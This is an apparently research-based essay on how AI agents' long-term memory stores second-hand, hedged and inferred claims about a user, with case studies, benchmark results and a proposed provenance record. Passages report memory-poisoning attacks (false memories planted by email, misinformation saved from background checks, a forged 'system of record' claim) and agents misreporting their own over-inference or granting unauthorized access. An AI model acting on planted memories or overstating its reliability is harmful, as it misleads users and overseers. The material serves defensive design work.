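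Like the simpler rule considered earlier, this one keeps out both the landlord's accusation and Maya's coeliac result, at least until she mentions the result herself. But information that the rule bars from one type may still be recorded as an event if it fits the definition of an event, so an agent could record that a letter had arrived.

The rule is too lenient in one respect, because it depends on who supplied a claim and not on whether that person would know. Its "fact" type covers lasting information about the outside world that the user supplied. If Maya says that her landlord never returned her deposit, that can be stored as a fact about the landlord, even though Maya is the other party to the same dispute.

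A looser rule accepts third parties' claims on matters within their competence, such as clinics on test results, airlines on bookings and employers on start dates. Under this rule, the agent would record the coeliac result on the day the letter arrived. But someone has to list which third parties are competent on which matters, and it is easy to make that list too broad. Because landlords keep rent records, someone building the agent might list them as competent on rent, and the agent would then record the landlord's suspicion about Maya as a fact.

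The two rules fail in different ways, and which failure is worse depends on the claim. If the agent misses the coeliac result, it may order Maya a meal that makes her ill, whereas a mistaken entry mostly leads to unnecessary questions about flour. For the debt, a false entry is worse because it could end up in her application for the next flat. A missing one does little harm, since Maya presumably knows what she owes and the letter is still in her mailbox. So a single rule for all third parties will handle one of these claims badly. Storing both as attributed claims avoids most of the damage, because the agent can check the clinic's letter when it books a restaurant and never has to record the debt as true. How sure it should be before acting on either claim is a separate decision, which comes later.

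When the agent does ask, it should ask about something the user controls. For example, it could say to Maya, "Your clinic wrote that your test showed coeliac disease. Should I avoid gluten when I book for you?" Only she can answer that, whereas if the agent asked "Do you have coeliac disease?", it would be asking her to confirm a laboratory finding. Asking is a bad option for item (e), because few people would welcome an assistant checking whether they had been convicted of fraud.

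### Forwarding a message, replying "ok" and staying silent

Third-party text often reaches the agent with some reaction from the user attached, and it is tempting to take the reaction as agreement.

Forwarding a message is quoting. If Maya forwards the landlord's note to a friend, she says that the landlord wrote it, and no rule in the logic leads from there to Maya saying that she owes the money. She may have forwarded it to complain. A comment can change this. Suppose she adds, "The landlord keeps careful records, so that will be right." Let d be the debt. She has now said two things:

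- Maya says (the landlord says d)
- Maya says ((the landlord says d) implies d)

Together these give "Maya says d". Here it is fair to attribute the consequence to her, because it is the point of her comment.

The meaning of "ok" depends on what came before it. After "Shall I order gluten-free from now on?" it accepts a specific proposal, but at the end of a long email thread it may mean only that the message arrived. The DyadMem instructions treat bare agreement as containing nothing to store. Other systems are less careful. An extraction prompt in *MemReader* (2026) covers statements by others that "impacted or were acknowledged by" the user, and keeps facts from the assistant's messages that the user "acknowledged or responded to". *AnchorMem* (2026) has nearly the same wording for conversations between two people. Read literally, "responded to" includes replies such as "No, that's wrong".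 The landlord's accusation would also qualify, since it surely affected Maya.

*PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing agent memory, lets untrusted text become trusted only after the software has shown it to the user word for word and the user has accepted it. The system then creates a new, confirmed copy and leaves the untrusted original unchanged. Text the user types counts as trusted, but pasted text does not, which makes sense because people mostly paste what others wrote. Acceptance shows that Maya saw a sentence and approved it, but the sentence may still be false if it concerns something she doesn't control.

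Users can also endorse only part of a claim. Suppose Maya writes "Pay the landlord what I owe" and only the landlord's email says that she owes two months' rent. She has accepted that she owes something, but the amount is still the landlord's claim. Under the labelling policy in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, the label follows the source that establishes the complete claim, even if the user has talked about the same topic.

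A user who doesn't respond to a claim has not endorsed it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, described earlier, agents acted on proposals that users had ignored. Silence is even weaker evidence of agreement when the user never saw the text. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that wakes at intervals to check sources such as email and news feeds. These background checks share a session with the user's conversation, and the model receives each one much like an ordinary message from the user. If nothing seems to need attention, the user sees nothing. In experiments on a replica of a social network for agents, routine saving put misinformation from such checks into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, even though the posts contained no hidden instructions.

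Those claims concerned software security, finance and academic references, and the agent was a version from January 2026, so the 91% figure is weak evidence of how often a current product would save gossip about its user. The experiments do show that material can enter memory without anyone having agreed to it. In the same experiments, apparent consensus among other accounts did most to make an agent follow misinformation within a session. An agent that treats agreement as joint endorsement of a claim therefore needs to check that the speakers are independent, because ten accounts can repeat one rumour. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can deliberately exploit weak control over what enters memory by planting false memories in an agent by email without the user noticing.

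### Conclusions that nobody stated

An inference comes only from the agent, and the agent controls very little about Maya's life. The agent still needs some inferences, even if others turn out wrong, as Gemini's guess about golf did. The practical problem is therefore how often models go beyond their evidence and whether they detect when they do.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four groups. A claim could restate the facts, extend them by one common-sense step, rest on a stereotype about the person's job or background, or have no basis at all. The last two groups count as over-inference:

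over-inference rate = (stereotyped + fabricated claims) / all claims

The rate ranged from 27% to 59% across tasks. It was highest for describing the apartment and near its lowest for choosing a gift. Across models, it ranged from 35% to 49%. A human annotator checked 400 of the claims and agreed with the model's over-inference label on 95% of them.

The top figure partly reflects the request, because nobody can describe an apartment they know nothing about without inventing things. An unsupported claim counted as over-inference even if it happened to match the person's hidden profile, so the rates measure missing evidence, not falsehood. Evidence is what matters for admission, since an agent can't see the hidden profile either. But the rates describe answers, not memory entries, and the risk to a profile comes later, when the agent saves memories. If an agent writes Maya a dating profile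 and then consolidates the session, it may save its own inventions as things it learned about her.

A smaller pilot tested whether such guesses build up. Twelve models kept profiles over eight rounds of conversation, and nine of them added inferred attributes at a roughly constant rate, about 5 to 15 per round. The five that added attributes fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier guesses, while two others removed 70% to 82%. The pilot used only two invented people, and its prompt told the models to preserve earlier attributes, so it can't show how a product with different instructions would behave.

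One safeguard is to have the model check its own claims before it saves them. Sun and colleagues tried this, and Qwen3-8B judged 13% of its claims to be over-inferences where the outside judge found 49%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to commit more, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With so few models, the confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so this pattern may be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that a low self-reported rate is no reason to choose a model. The check was more useful within a single model, where it ranked unsupported claims above supported ones with scores from 0.58 to 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A builder can use it to decide which entries to examine first.

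*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved, from the data of 80 people who had requested their records under European privacy law and donated them. A search for words such as "remember" and "store" found an explicit request behind only 4% of the memories. ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted, although the search would have missed requests that were worded differently.

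On average, about 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which Dash and colleagues describe as 84% of the memories being directly grounded in what users said. That history included earlier memories, so one mistaken memory could support the next. The overlap with only the message that triggered the memory was 47%. Word overlap also can't reveal a speaker error, since "User has gone vegetarian" shares its important words with Tunde's text message.

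In their other, more informative check, GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the history. It classed 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One weak entry was "User likes Nirvana", from a request for bands like Nirvana. That is probably right, but the user never said so. The researchers read some of the low-rated entries themselves and found that a few might have come from files the user had uploaded, which GPT-4o had not seen. These entries matter most here because a file can contain anybody's claims, but the study didn't trace whose claims they were.

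The Nirvana case suggests an easy precaution. The agent can store what happened, "asked for bands like Nirvana", and leave a later model to draw the conclusion if it needs one. If the agent stores the conclusion, it should mark it as an inference and keep the request next to it.

### Enforcing the rule outside the model

A rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it, but ordinary software can enforce part of the rule whatever the model does. This technique is called *information-flow control*. It attaches labels to data and carries them along as a program copies and combines the data. An *integrity label* records which sources influenced a piece of data. Before a sensitive step, such as writing to the user profile, the software checks the label and blocks the step if the sources aren't trusted enough.

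*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives a small example. A program fetches a page from phony.com, and the label on the running computation changes to "phony.com". The program then tries to write the content to a destination that requires the user's level of integrity, and the software blocks the write with an error. The check does not depend on the page's wording, so a more persuasive page would not change the result.

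When data from several sources comes together, the usual rule is to keep the lowest level. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory design for agents, applies this to entries that a model derives from other text, following a policy that Biba published in 1977. For an entry m derived from inputs x₁ to xₙ,

label(m) = min(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ))

Only the owner can raise the level afterwards. A summary of Maya's chat and the landlord's email would have the email's level, so the software would not let it into the profile as a plain fact.

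*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that tracks integrity and secrecy labels through its tool calls and refuses any call that would break the policy. Its guarantee covers the explicit data flows it tracks and doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. In AgentDojo, a test suite in which some of the data contains hostile instructions, FIDES completed a wide range of tasks securely with a "modest loss in utility". CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses two models. One plans from the user's request alone, and the other reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. An email can then supply a value for the plan, such as an address, but can't add a step like "update the profile". This separation is awkward for requests such as "do whatever this letter asks", where the steps depend on the untrusted text.

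Neither guarantee automatically carries over to lasting memory. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, so an entry saved today would have no label when the agent reads it next month. MemLineage attaches the label to the entry itself.

Labels also make memories less useful, and coarse labels do this the most. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. A single label for the whole session would have to mark everything in it as both untrusted and secret, which would make most of its memories unusable, so AgentKernel labels each entry separately.

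*When Memory Becomes Authority* measures this with paired tests. Both tests in a pair use the same claim and the same later task, but the claim comes from the user in one and from a source that couldn't authorize the action in the other.

| Labels on the stored claim | Forbidden actions carried out | Permitted actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Lowest level in the whole session | 5.1% | 5.1% |
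| Correct label for each entry | 5.8% | 53.9% |

Without labels, the agents could barely distinguish the two cases. The session-wide label blocked almost everything. Correct labels on each entry blocked most of the forbidden actions without making the agents less useful.

Labels are hard to get right once a language model has rewritten the text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) treats this as an open research problem, because models paraphrase and combine their inputs and can lose the labels in the process. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, a second model picked the message that mainly supported each entry, and fixed code then assigned a label based on whether the user, the assistant or a tool had produced that message. These labels matched the reference for 98.7% of 4,453 entries and gave too much authority to 0.6%. In the full system, forbidden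 actions fell from 59 out of 350 cases to none, and the number of permitted actions hardly changed.

This is a strong result, but the labels again depend partly on a model's judgement, and 0.6% of that many entries is still about 27 mistakes. The underlying conversations were customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies. The scheme also gave the user's messages full authority, so unlike PerMIT, it would trust an email that Maya pasted into the chat.

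An integrity label cannot establish that the clinic is right or the landlord is wrong. But if it names a verified sender instead of recording only "incoming email", the builder can write a policy that treats the two differently. For Maya, the code might create plain entries about her preferences and plans only from text she typed or confirmed. It might store test results from a verified clinic as entries attributed to the clinic, and keep the landlord's note out of the profile unless she asks to keep it.

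## What summarising does to second-hand and uncertain claims

Suppose the admission policy works and Maya's agent stores the landlord's note only as an attributed claim. The entry can still go wrong whenever a language model rewrites it. Consolidation produces short sentences that make sense on their own, so it tends to drop context. With a second-hand claim, much of the meaning is in the context: who said it, when, how sure they were and under what condition. Let the landlord's note have one more sentence, "Ignore this if the deposit covered it." The entry could then change like this:

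| Rewrite | Stored text | What this rewrite lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A former landlord believes that Maya left owing two months' rent, unless her deposit covered it. | The date of the note, the agency that forwarded it, and the warning that nobody has confirmed the debt |
| 2 | A former landlord says that Maya left owing two months' rent. | The condition and the landlord's doubt |
| 3 | Maya left owing two months' rent. | The speaker |
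| 4 | Maya owes two months' rent. | The time, because a debt at the end of a tenancy has become a debt today |

Each change is small, and a human editor might well replace "believes" with "says" to tidy the sentence. By the fourth rewrite, though, the entry contains nothing to indicate to a later model that it might be wrong. The sequence is invented, but researchers have observed each of these kinds of loss in real memory systems.

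### Casual remarks stored as facts

Alex Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence*, from June 2026, tests both what memory products store and what agents do with it. Kwon told two products, Mem0 and LangMem, that a colleague called Alice had become an administrator, using five different wordings. One mentioned it in passing, after a remark about a broken coffee machine: "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and LangMem stored "Alice was promoted to admin last week", a date that will be wrong a week later. Both products turned all five remarks into flat statements with no speaker. A control that saved each message word for word did this to none of them.

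Kwon calls these remarks hedged, but the five wordings are only casual and contain no phrase like "probably" or "I heard". The test shows that consolidation removes the speaker and the offhand tone, but not that it would remove an explicit "I believe". The control also had an advantage, because it put "user:" before each message and the scoring counted that as naming the speaker. The speaker isn't always lost, either. When Kwon used GPT-4o-mini to extract the facts for Mem0, the speaker disappeared from only two of the five.

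A smaller test did use real hedges. Kwon gave claims about 12 people to Zep, a product that stores facts as a graph and tracks when they change. Zep turned none of the "probably" claims into flat facts, but it did so with 11 of the 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to someone. The landlord's note reaches Maya's agent second-hand, so a system like Zep may well store it as fact too.

### How agents respond to the wording

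Kwon next placed a false claim about Alice directly in an agent's prompt, as if it had come from memory. The agent controlled access to files and could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it couldn't determine Alice's clearance. Alice was actually a "viewer", the lowest of four levels. Kwon tested five models as the agent: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B.

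| Wording of the false claim | Rate of unauthorized grants across the five models |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 0.81 on every model |
| The same, with "a user states" | 0.47 to 0.81 |
| The same, falsely credited to the "system of record" | 0.81 on every model |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| A hedged claim with "a user thinks" | 0.00 on every model |
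| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0.00 to 0.01 |

The rate of 0.81 recurs because an agent that always believes the claim gets that rate on the mix of requests Kwon wrote. These agents therefore treated the flat wording exactly like a verified fact.

The second row complicates the advice to store third-party claims with their speaker. Naming a speaker made a clear difference only for Haiku, which dropped to 0.47. The other models acted on "a user states" almost as readily as on the bare claim, whereas "a user thinks" stopped all five. In the landlord's entry, "believes" may therefore protect Maya more than "a former landlord" does. If so, the second rewrite in the table above is the harmful one. A speaker's name is still useful to Maya when she inspects her profile, and to software that applies different rules to different speakers.

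Some hedges barely worked. "Alice is reportedly an admin" had the full 0.81 on four models and 0.68 on Llama. In a related test of "I heard", Sonnet granted nothing and Llama granted everything the claim would have allowed. The agents' written reasoning shows two causes. In 18 of its 19 grants on "reportedly", Sonnet wrote that the evidence was weak but granted the request anyway. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the weakness. Kwon also checked whether the agents simply tended to approve requests, by making Alice a real administrator and listing her as a viewer in the memory. All three models in that test denied every legitimate request.

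All of this can happen without an attacker. Kwon wrote sessions in which someone mentions Alice's promotion early on, followed by unrelated talk. When the same session later said she had lost the role, Mem0 and LangMem both updated their entries, and Sonnet granted none of 16 requests. When she lost the role but the memory system received no record of it, Sonnet wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The same could easily happen to Maya. If she pays the overdue rent by bank transfer and her agent can't see her bank account, "Maya owes two months' rent" stays in her profile.

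### Labels, warnings and a second source

An obvious remedy is to leave the stored sentence alone and attach a label saying that nobody has verified it. In Kwon's access test, every model wrongly granted 0.77 of requests when the flat claim had no label. Adding the label helped with some models and did nothing with others:

| Model | Wrong grants with an "unverified" label |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 |
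| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 (no change) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.77 (no change) |

Kwon argues that a label next to a confident sentence leaves the sentence as confident as before, so doubt has to be part of the claim. Most of the results fit this explanation, but "recorded but never verified" sounds much like a label, and it nearly eliminated wrong grants in the earlier test. The effect evidently depends on small differences in wording, so a builder should test the exact label the product will use.

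Kwon also tried a stronger warning, which told the agent not to trust the memory and to escalate any decision that depended on it. This cut wrong grants to zero on every model. But when Kwon repeated the test with Alice's correct clearance in memory, every model given this warning stopped using the memory and escalated every request. The milder label also led to unnecessary escalations in this test, ranging from none on Qwen to 0.74 on Haiku.

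A second source worked much better. When Kwon gave three of the models an authoritative staff directory to check, they decided every case correctly without escalating any, even though the memory was still wrong and even when they weren't warned about it. But Kwon had made sure the directory was always right, and few personal claims can be checked against anything like it. For the rent, Maya's bank statements would be a good second source.

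A system can also prevent the damage when it writes the entry. Kwon's default extraction prompt asked for short standalone facts that a later agent could rely on. An alternative told the model to keep any hedge or attribution and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled one. On hearsay, this reduced wrong grants from 0.45 to 0.10 without losing any of the five claims. Agents still acted normally on confident statements. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) likewise changes how a system records what it was told, and tests this with invented claims about fictional colleagues. A prompt takes little effort to change, so builders should try this first. It does not protect against someone who lies confidently, since the false "system of record" fooled every model.

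These rates shouldn't be applied to a personal assistant. They cover only scenarios that one researcher wrote by hand. All five main models are now out of date, and newer ones may handle doubt better. The average rate for hearsay wordings fell to 0.05 with GPT-5.4, which Kwon tested separately, but only to 0.41 with GPT-5.4-mini. But even a better model can't take a hedge into account if consolidation has already deleted it.

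Access control also differs from most uses of a profile, because the agent had to reach a decision and Alice's clearance was its only evidence. An agent drafting Maya's application for a new flat has other material and could leave the debt out. The effect of a hedge depends on the task. In Kwon's second task, an agent approved expenses using an inflated figure for the remaining budget. Flat claims again had the same effect with or without a named source, and every model wrongly approved 38% of requests. But this time "probably" clearly helped only Haiku, whose rate fell to 5%, while the others stayed between 30% and 38%. Agents will probably rely more on flat claims than on doubtful ones, but how much protection a hedge gives is much less predictable.

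### Conditions that disappear

A summary can preserve who made a claim and how sure they were, but still make the claim false by dropping an "only if" or an "unless". *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with Conditional-Facts. Each item is a short essay with a rule about an invented character embedded in it, such as that Sylas draws elaborate maps only after he has finished a negotiation. The memory system stores the essay, and a model given only the retrieved entries is then asked whether Sylas would draw a map after quietly meditating. If the entry records only that Sylas draws maps, the model has no reason to answer no.

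The test has 100 easy items, where one sentence contains the whole rule, and 100 hard ones, where the rule is split over three separated sentences. One sentence gives the habit, another gives the circumstances, and a third links them with a phrase like "it's usually in those moods". The landlord's note resembles the hard items because the debt and the sentence about the deposit appear in separate places, and the reader has to connect them.

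Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems, including Mem0 and A-Mem. On the hard items, all four damaged or removed important details during summarising. In one essay, a character called Thorne builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The retrieved entries included the fact that he builds them and that he keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, the model's answer was that he probably wouldn't, though he might tinker. The essay supported a plain no, so in this case summarising added doubt.

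Retrieving more entries helped little where summarising had caused the error, since a condition that nobody stored can't be found. Using a stronger model inside the memory system didn't generally help either. Garg and colleagues conclude that the designs are the limit, but several of the models they compared were small ones, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5, so a much stronger model might still do better. The essays are also artificial, and the characters' habits are odd enough that a summariser might reasonably think them unimportant. Their other example of a summary failure, which shortens "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts", is closer to what a profile would contain. (*MemFail* also tests whether a system confuses two people, which the section on testing covers.)

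### True pieces joined into a false claim

Summarising can add meaning as well as remove it. Maya said that she is moving to Leeds, and the landlord wrote that she left owing rent. A model that combines both in one entry might write "Maya is moving to Leeds because she owes rent", although neither Maya nor the landlord said that the rent was the reason for the move.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, give a definition that rules this out. They break a stored memory *m* into O(m), the set of everything that must hold for it to be true, including the links between its parts. Given the evidence E,

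supported(m, E) = 1 if E supports every o in O(m), and 0 otherwise

For the invented entry about Maya, O(m) contains the move, the debt and the causal link. The evidence supports the move, but it supports the debt only as a landlord's belief and doesn't support the link, so the entry fails even if the debt is real.

Liu and Zhao applied this to 400 entries that two memory systems had written from public collections of long conversations. Two model annotators labelled each entry, and a third settled disagreements. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of its labels. Of the 391 entries with a clear verdict, 78, or one in five, were unsupported or contradicted by the earlier conversation that their search found.

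The errors are easy to miss. One speaker said he was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months, but the stored entry recorded that he had been learning the violin for about four months. Another, Sam, was still learning to draw and separately mentioned being frustrated with a new phone, but the memory recorded frustration with the drawing. A woman hoped to set up a sports academy and had a supportive social circle, but the entry described her as already building the academy with their support.

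Listing sources next to an entry doesn't catch all of this. The violin entry passed when the annotators saw only the passages it cited, and failed when they saw more of the conversation. Many other entries had more support than their citations showed. In one collection 42.5% of entries lacked enough support in their own citations, and in the other 51% did, but earlier parts of the conversation supplied it for about 60% of them. Software that deletes every entry with incomplete citations would therefore lose a lot of good information.

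Using another model to check the entries was also unreliable. Liu and Zhao had three models check them in several ways, and depending on the model and method, they accepted between 59% and 90% of the bad ones. In a controlled test with the evidence scattered across a conversation, Qwen3-30B caught only about one in ten false combinations. It rejected most of them when Liu and Zhao replaced the true pieces with irrelevant text of the same length, so the familiar pieces seem to have made the false link convincing. Adding more checks caused Gemma to reject valid entries. When it had to confirm four additional details, all of them true, the share of valid entries it accepted fell from 93% to 3%.

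The problem grows if a system keeps rewriting its own entries. Liu and Zhao followed entries through several rounds of rewriting and counted how many had changed an event's time or status, such as planned or uncertain.

| Model that rewrote the entries | Changed timing, at extraction → after round 4 | Changed status, at extraction → after round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4% → 69.7% | 15.8% → 78.1% |
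| Qwen | 7.0% → 91.1% | 12.0% → 92.6% |

The set of entries and some settings also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

An experiment on puzzles isolates the effect better. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual reasoning problems that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without memory, and had it condense the correct solutions into written lessons. Its score on those problems stayed at 100% when it condensed all the solutions together, but fell to 53% by the tenth round when it updated the lessons after every problem. In a longer run on a larger set, agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 managed their own memory, and their accuracy rose at first and then fell by 12 and 10 points. Lessons about puzzles aren't facts about people, but the comparison suggests that in both cases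 an agent should rewrite an entry from the original text, not from the last summary.

### When to keep the original words

All this might suggest that an agent should never summarise. But there are good reasons to do it, and cost is the most obvious. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, compared sending the whole conversation history to a model with storing extracted facts in Mem0. For N requests, their cost formulas amount to

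full history: F + (N − 1) × c
extracted facts: W + N × r

Reading a full history of about 100,000 tokens cost 2.65 cents the first time and about 0.36 cents each time after that. Extracting the facts cost about 4.37 cents once, and answering from a few of them cost about 0.13 cents per request. Extraction became cheaper overall at the tenth request. By the twentieth, it had cost 7.0 cents in total, compared with 9.5 cents for reading the full history each time.

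Saving 2.5 cents per user matters to a company with millions of users, but it greatly reduced accuracy. On LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chat histories, the same model answered 82% of questions correctly with the full history and 49% with extracted facts. The gap was much smaller, 70% against 62%, on a test of stable personal details and preferences. Extraction had compressed the history about 35 to 1, and dates were among the first details lost. When asked how many days separated two museum visits, the memory system answered zero because it had stored only an interest in art-themed day trips.

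Updating should be another advantage over a raw history, which keeps the old fact alongside the new one, but in practice it works unevenly. Kwon's two products correctly handled a correction made in the same session, but in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test, Mem0 still had a user attending yoga twice a week after she had said she went three times a week. Mem0 later abandoned this kind of updating. The company explains in *the token efficient memory algorithm* that overwriting sometimes erased important parts of the original fact, and that deleting sometimes removed information that would be useful later. Since April 2026, its software has only added entries. On its package page, Mem0 reports that its LongMemEval score rose from 67.8 to 94.4, using about 7,000 tokens and one second per query. According to Mem0's *the token efficient memory algorithm now has temporal reasoning* (2026), sending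 the full history routinely takes over 25,000 tokens. The scores are for the company's paid service, and they measure whether answers are right, not whether entries preserve who made a claim or how uncertain it was. They do show that older results for Mem0 are a poor guide to how well it recalls things today.

An agent can also take a middle course between sending everything and storing only summaries: it can save the original text, cut it into passages and retrieve the few that matter. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) compared this with extraction, changing only what the system stored. Original passages scored 67.4% against 45.4% for extraction on LongMemEval, and 43.9% against 28.0% on LoCoMo, another test of long conversations. They cost 65% more per query, but because more answers were right, the cost per correct answer was nearly the same. Extraction did worse partly because an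 extractor must decide what matters before anyone has asked a question. In the paper's example, a user tells a programming assistant to use type hints "everywhere", and a summary that says the user prefers type hints loses the word that made it an instruction.

Original passages also have weaknesses. On 446 questions with no answer in the conversation, An's system correctly declined to answer only 6.5% of the time with passages, compared with 15% with extracted facts. A passage can mislead a model just by being on the right topic. Garg and colleagues found that storing whole conversations worked best on conditional facts and worst when the answer required several scattered pieces of information. An's passages were only 512 characters long, and a cut at the wrong place could separate "My bookkeeper wrote in June" from the bookkeeper's words. Keeping the original wording prevents only the errors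 that rewriting introduces. In Kwon's test, every model except Sonnet still acted on the casual remark about Alice when it came from the word-for-word store.

Whether it is practical to store text verbatim depends on how much there is and whether the model has to read all of it. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025), from Salesforce AI Research, found that sending the full history worked best for a user's first 30 conversations and remained practical up to about 150. Prices and models have changed since then, so these limits are only rough. A mailbox is usually too big to send in full, so the agent has to search it, but it doesn't have to discard the original messages, since the mail provider keeps them anyway.

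An also tried storing extracted facts and original passages together, and accuracy was not significantly lower than with passages alone. Storing both suits a profile well, because some facts, such as Maya's preference for aisle seats, lose little when a model shortens them. For a third party's claim, the agent can search a short entry, then read the original sentences before relying on the claim. The entry needs to record where to find the original. The landlord's note is only a few lines long, so keeping it takes little space.

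## Storing a claim together with its source

Maya's agent can follow a link to the landlord's email to check what the landlord wrote, but the stored entry also needs to keep some information about the claim itself. Rereading the email for every request would be slow, and the email can't show whether Maya has since denied the debt. *Voice Agents* (2026) calls it "provenance loss" when consolidation obscures a statement's source, its time or a later correction. It recommends that any entry with serious consequences keep all three, along with whose memory it belongs to.

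### A record with nine fields

The table shows a suitable record for four of the five items in Maya's account. The dates and some of the wording are invented.

| Field | (a) The move | (b) The rent | (c) Tunde's diet | (d) The test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Maya plans to move to Leeds in May | A former landlord believes that Maya left owing two months' rent, unless her deposit covered it | Maya's brother Tunde said, as Maya quotes him, that he has gone vegetarian | A clinic wrote that Maya's test showed coeliac disease |
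| Exact wording | "I'm moving to Leeds in May" | "I believe she left owing two months' rent"; "Ignore this if the deposit covered it" | "I've gone vegetarian" | "Your test showed coeliac disease" |
| Speaker | Maya | The former landlord, in a note that a letting agency forwarded | Tunde, as Maya quotes him | The clinic |
| Subject | Maya | Maya | Tunde | Maya |
| How the speaker knows | It is her plan | Unclear; the note cites a bookkeeper | It is his diet | It ran the test |
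| Date said | 10 March | 2 March | 14 March | 20 March |
| Date valid | From May | End of the tenancy, date unknown | From about 14 March | Date of the test |
| Status | Asserted | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Original | Message in Maya's chat | Landlord's layer of the agency's email | Quotation in Maya's email to Ben | Clinic's email |

A claim is "asserted" if the user said it about herself, "reported" if it came from someone else, and "inferred" if the agent concluded it. If the claim is disputed, the software should add "disputed" to the earlier status without replacing it. For example, if Maya says she owes nothing, the landlord's claim is still a report, so the software should mark it both "reported" and "disputed" and store her denial as a separate record.

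Once May has passed, the agent can tell from the stored dates that Maya's plan is out of date and ask whether she moved. The link to the original should lead to the specific quoted or forwarded part of the email, because a link to the whole message would make the agency look like the source of the landlord's claim.

Item (e), the fraud conviction, has no column because it is about a different Maya Okafor and the admission policy excludes it. Once the agent has established this, ordinary software can keep the record out of the profile without judging anything else about it.

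An inference has no speaker or exact wording, so its record needs to include the evidence and the rule that led to it. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied entries that a model inferred, such as a list of the user's important contacts based on calendar records and the user's own definition of "important". When the records or the definition changed, none of the four open models tested inferred more than a quarter of the changed values correctly. Ordinary code that applied the definition got at least 91% right, and a Claude model came close to that when it could see every relevant record.

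Software can also use links to the evidence to find which entries to recheck when a source changes. But Xu and colleagues found that links based on a model's citations miss records that become relevant later. If Maya's bank emails her to confirm a payment to the landlord, that email isn't part of the thread about the debt, so nothing would prompt the software to recheck the rent entry.

A flat list of facts for the same account might look like this:

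- Moving to Leeds in May
- Owes two months' rent
- Vegetarian
- Has coeliac disease
- Convicted of fraud

Only the first line is an adequate record, and it will be out of date by June. A model that reads the list can't distinguish that line from the others.

### SpeakerMem-R1 separates the speaker from the subject

*SPEAKERMEM-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for group chats that comes close to this record. Each entry has a "source", the speaker who said or observed something, and an "owner", the subject it concerns. For "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", the source is Alice and the owner is Bob.

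The system works in five steps:

1. Software saves every message word for word, with its speaker, time and channel. No model is involved.
2. A language model called the Writer reads a batch of new messages, the list of participants and the current derived records. It can add a record, update one or do nothing.
3. Fixed code checks the Writer's output, for example that the record it wants to update exists. The code then links each derived record to the messages that support it.
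4. For an update, the code appends a new record and marks the old one as superseded, but keeps it.
5. When a question arrives, the system searches the messages and the derived records separately, and gives the answering model a selection from both.

Keeping both kinds of record helped. On three tests with group conversations, removing the original messages lowered accuracy by 15 to 27 percentage points, and removing the derived records lowered it by 6 to 14 points. This agrees with the evidence in the last section for storing original passages. But Zheng and colleagues did not test a version with the speaker and subject merged into one field, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from separating them.

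An update can attribute a claim to the wrong person, because the new version copies the source and owner of the record it replaces, even if someone else supplied the new information. Suppose the landlord's claim is in the store and Maya later writes that she has paid. The Writer's instructions call for an update when a status changes, such as from "blocked" to "resolved", so the Writer could append "Maya has paid the rent" with the landlord as the source, which is a speaker error. The instructions also require separate records when people disagree, but that wouldn't prevent the error because a payment isn't a disagreement. The mistake could still be found, since Maya's original message would carry her name, but it would be better to record who supplied each update.

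Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, to act as the Writer. Part of its reward compares each record it writes, *i*, with a reference record, *j*:

score(i, j) = similarity(i, j) if the owner, source and category all match and the similarity is at least 0.5; otherwise 0

A record with the right words but the wrong speaker scores zero. Training with the full reward, which also has other parts, raised accuracy on 305 questions from 57% to 68%. A much larger model in the same role reached 71%. Another model wrote the reference records for the real conversations, so the small Writer may have learned that model's mistakes about who said what.

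The design also assumes that each message is labeled with its sender. In a group chat the software supplies the name, but the system would first have to split an email into layers.

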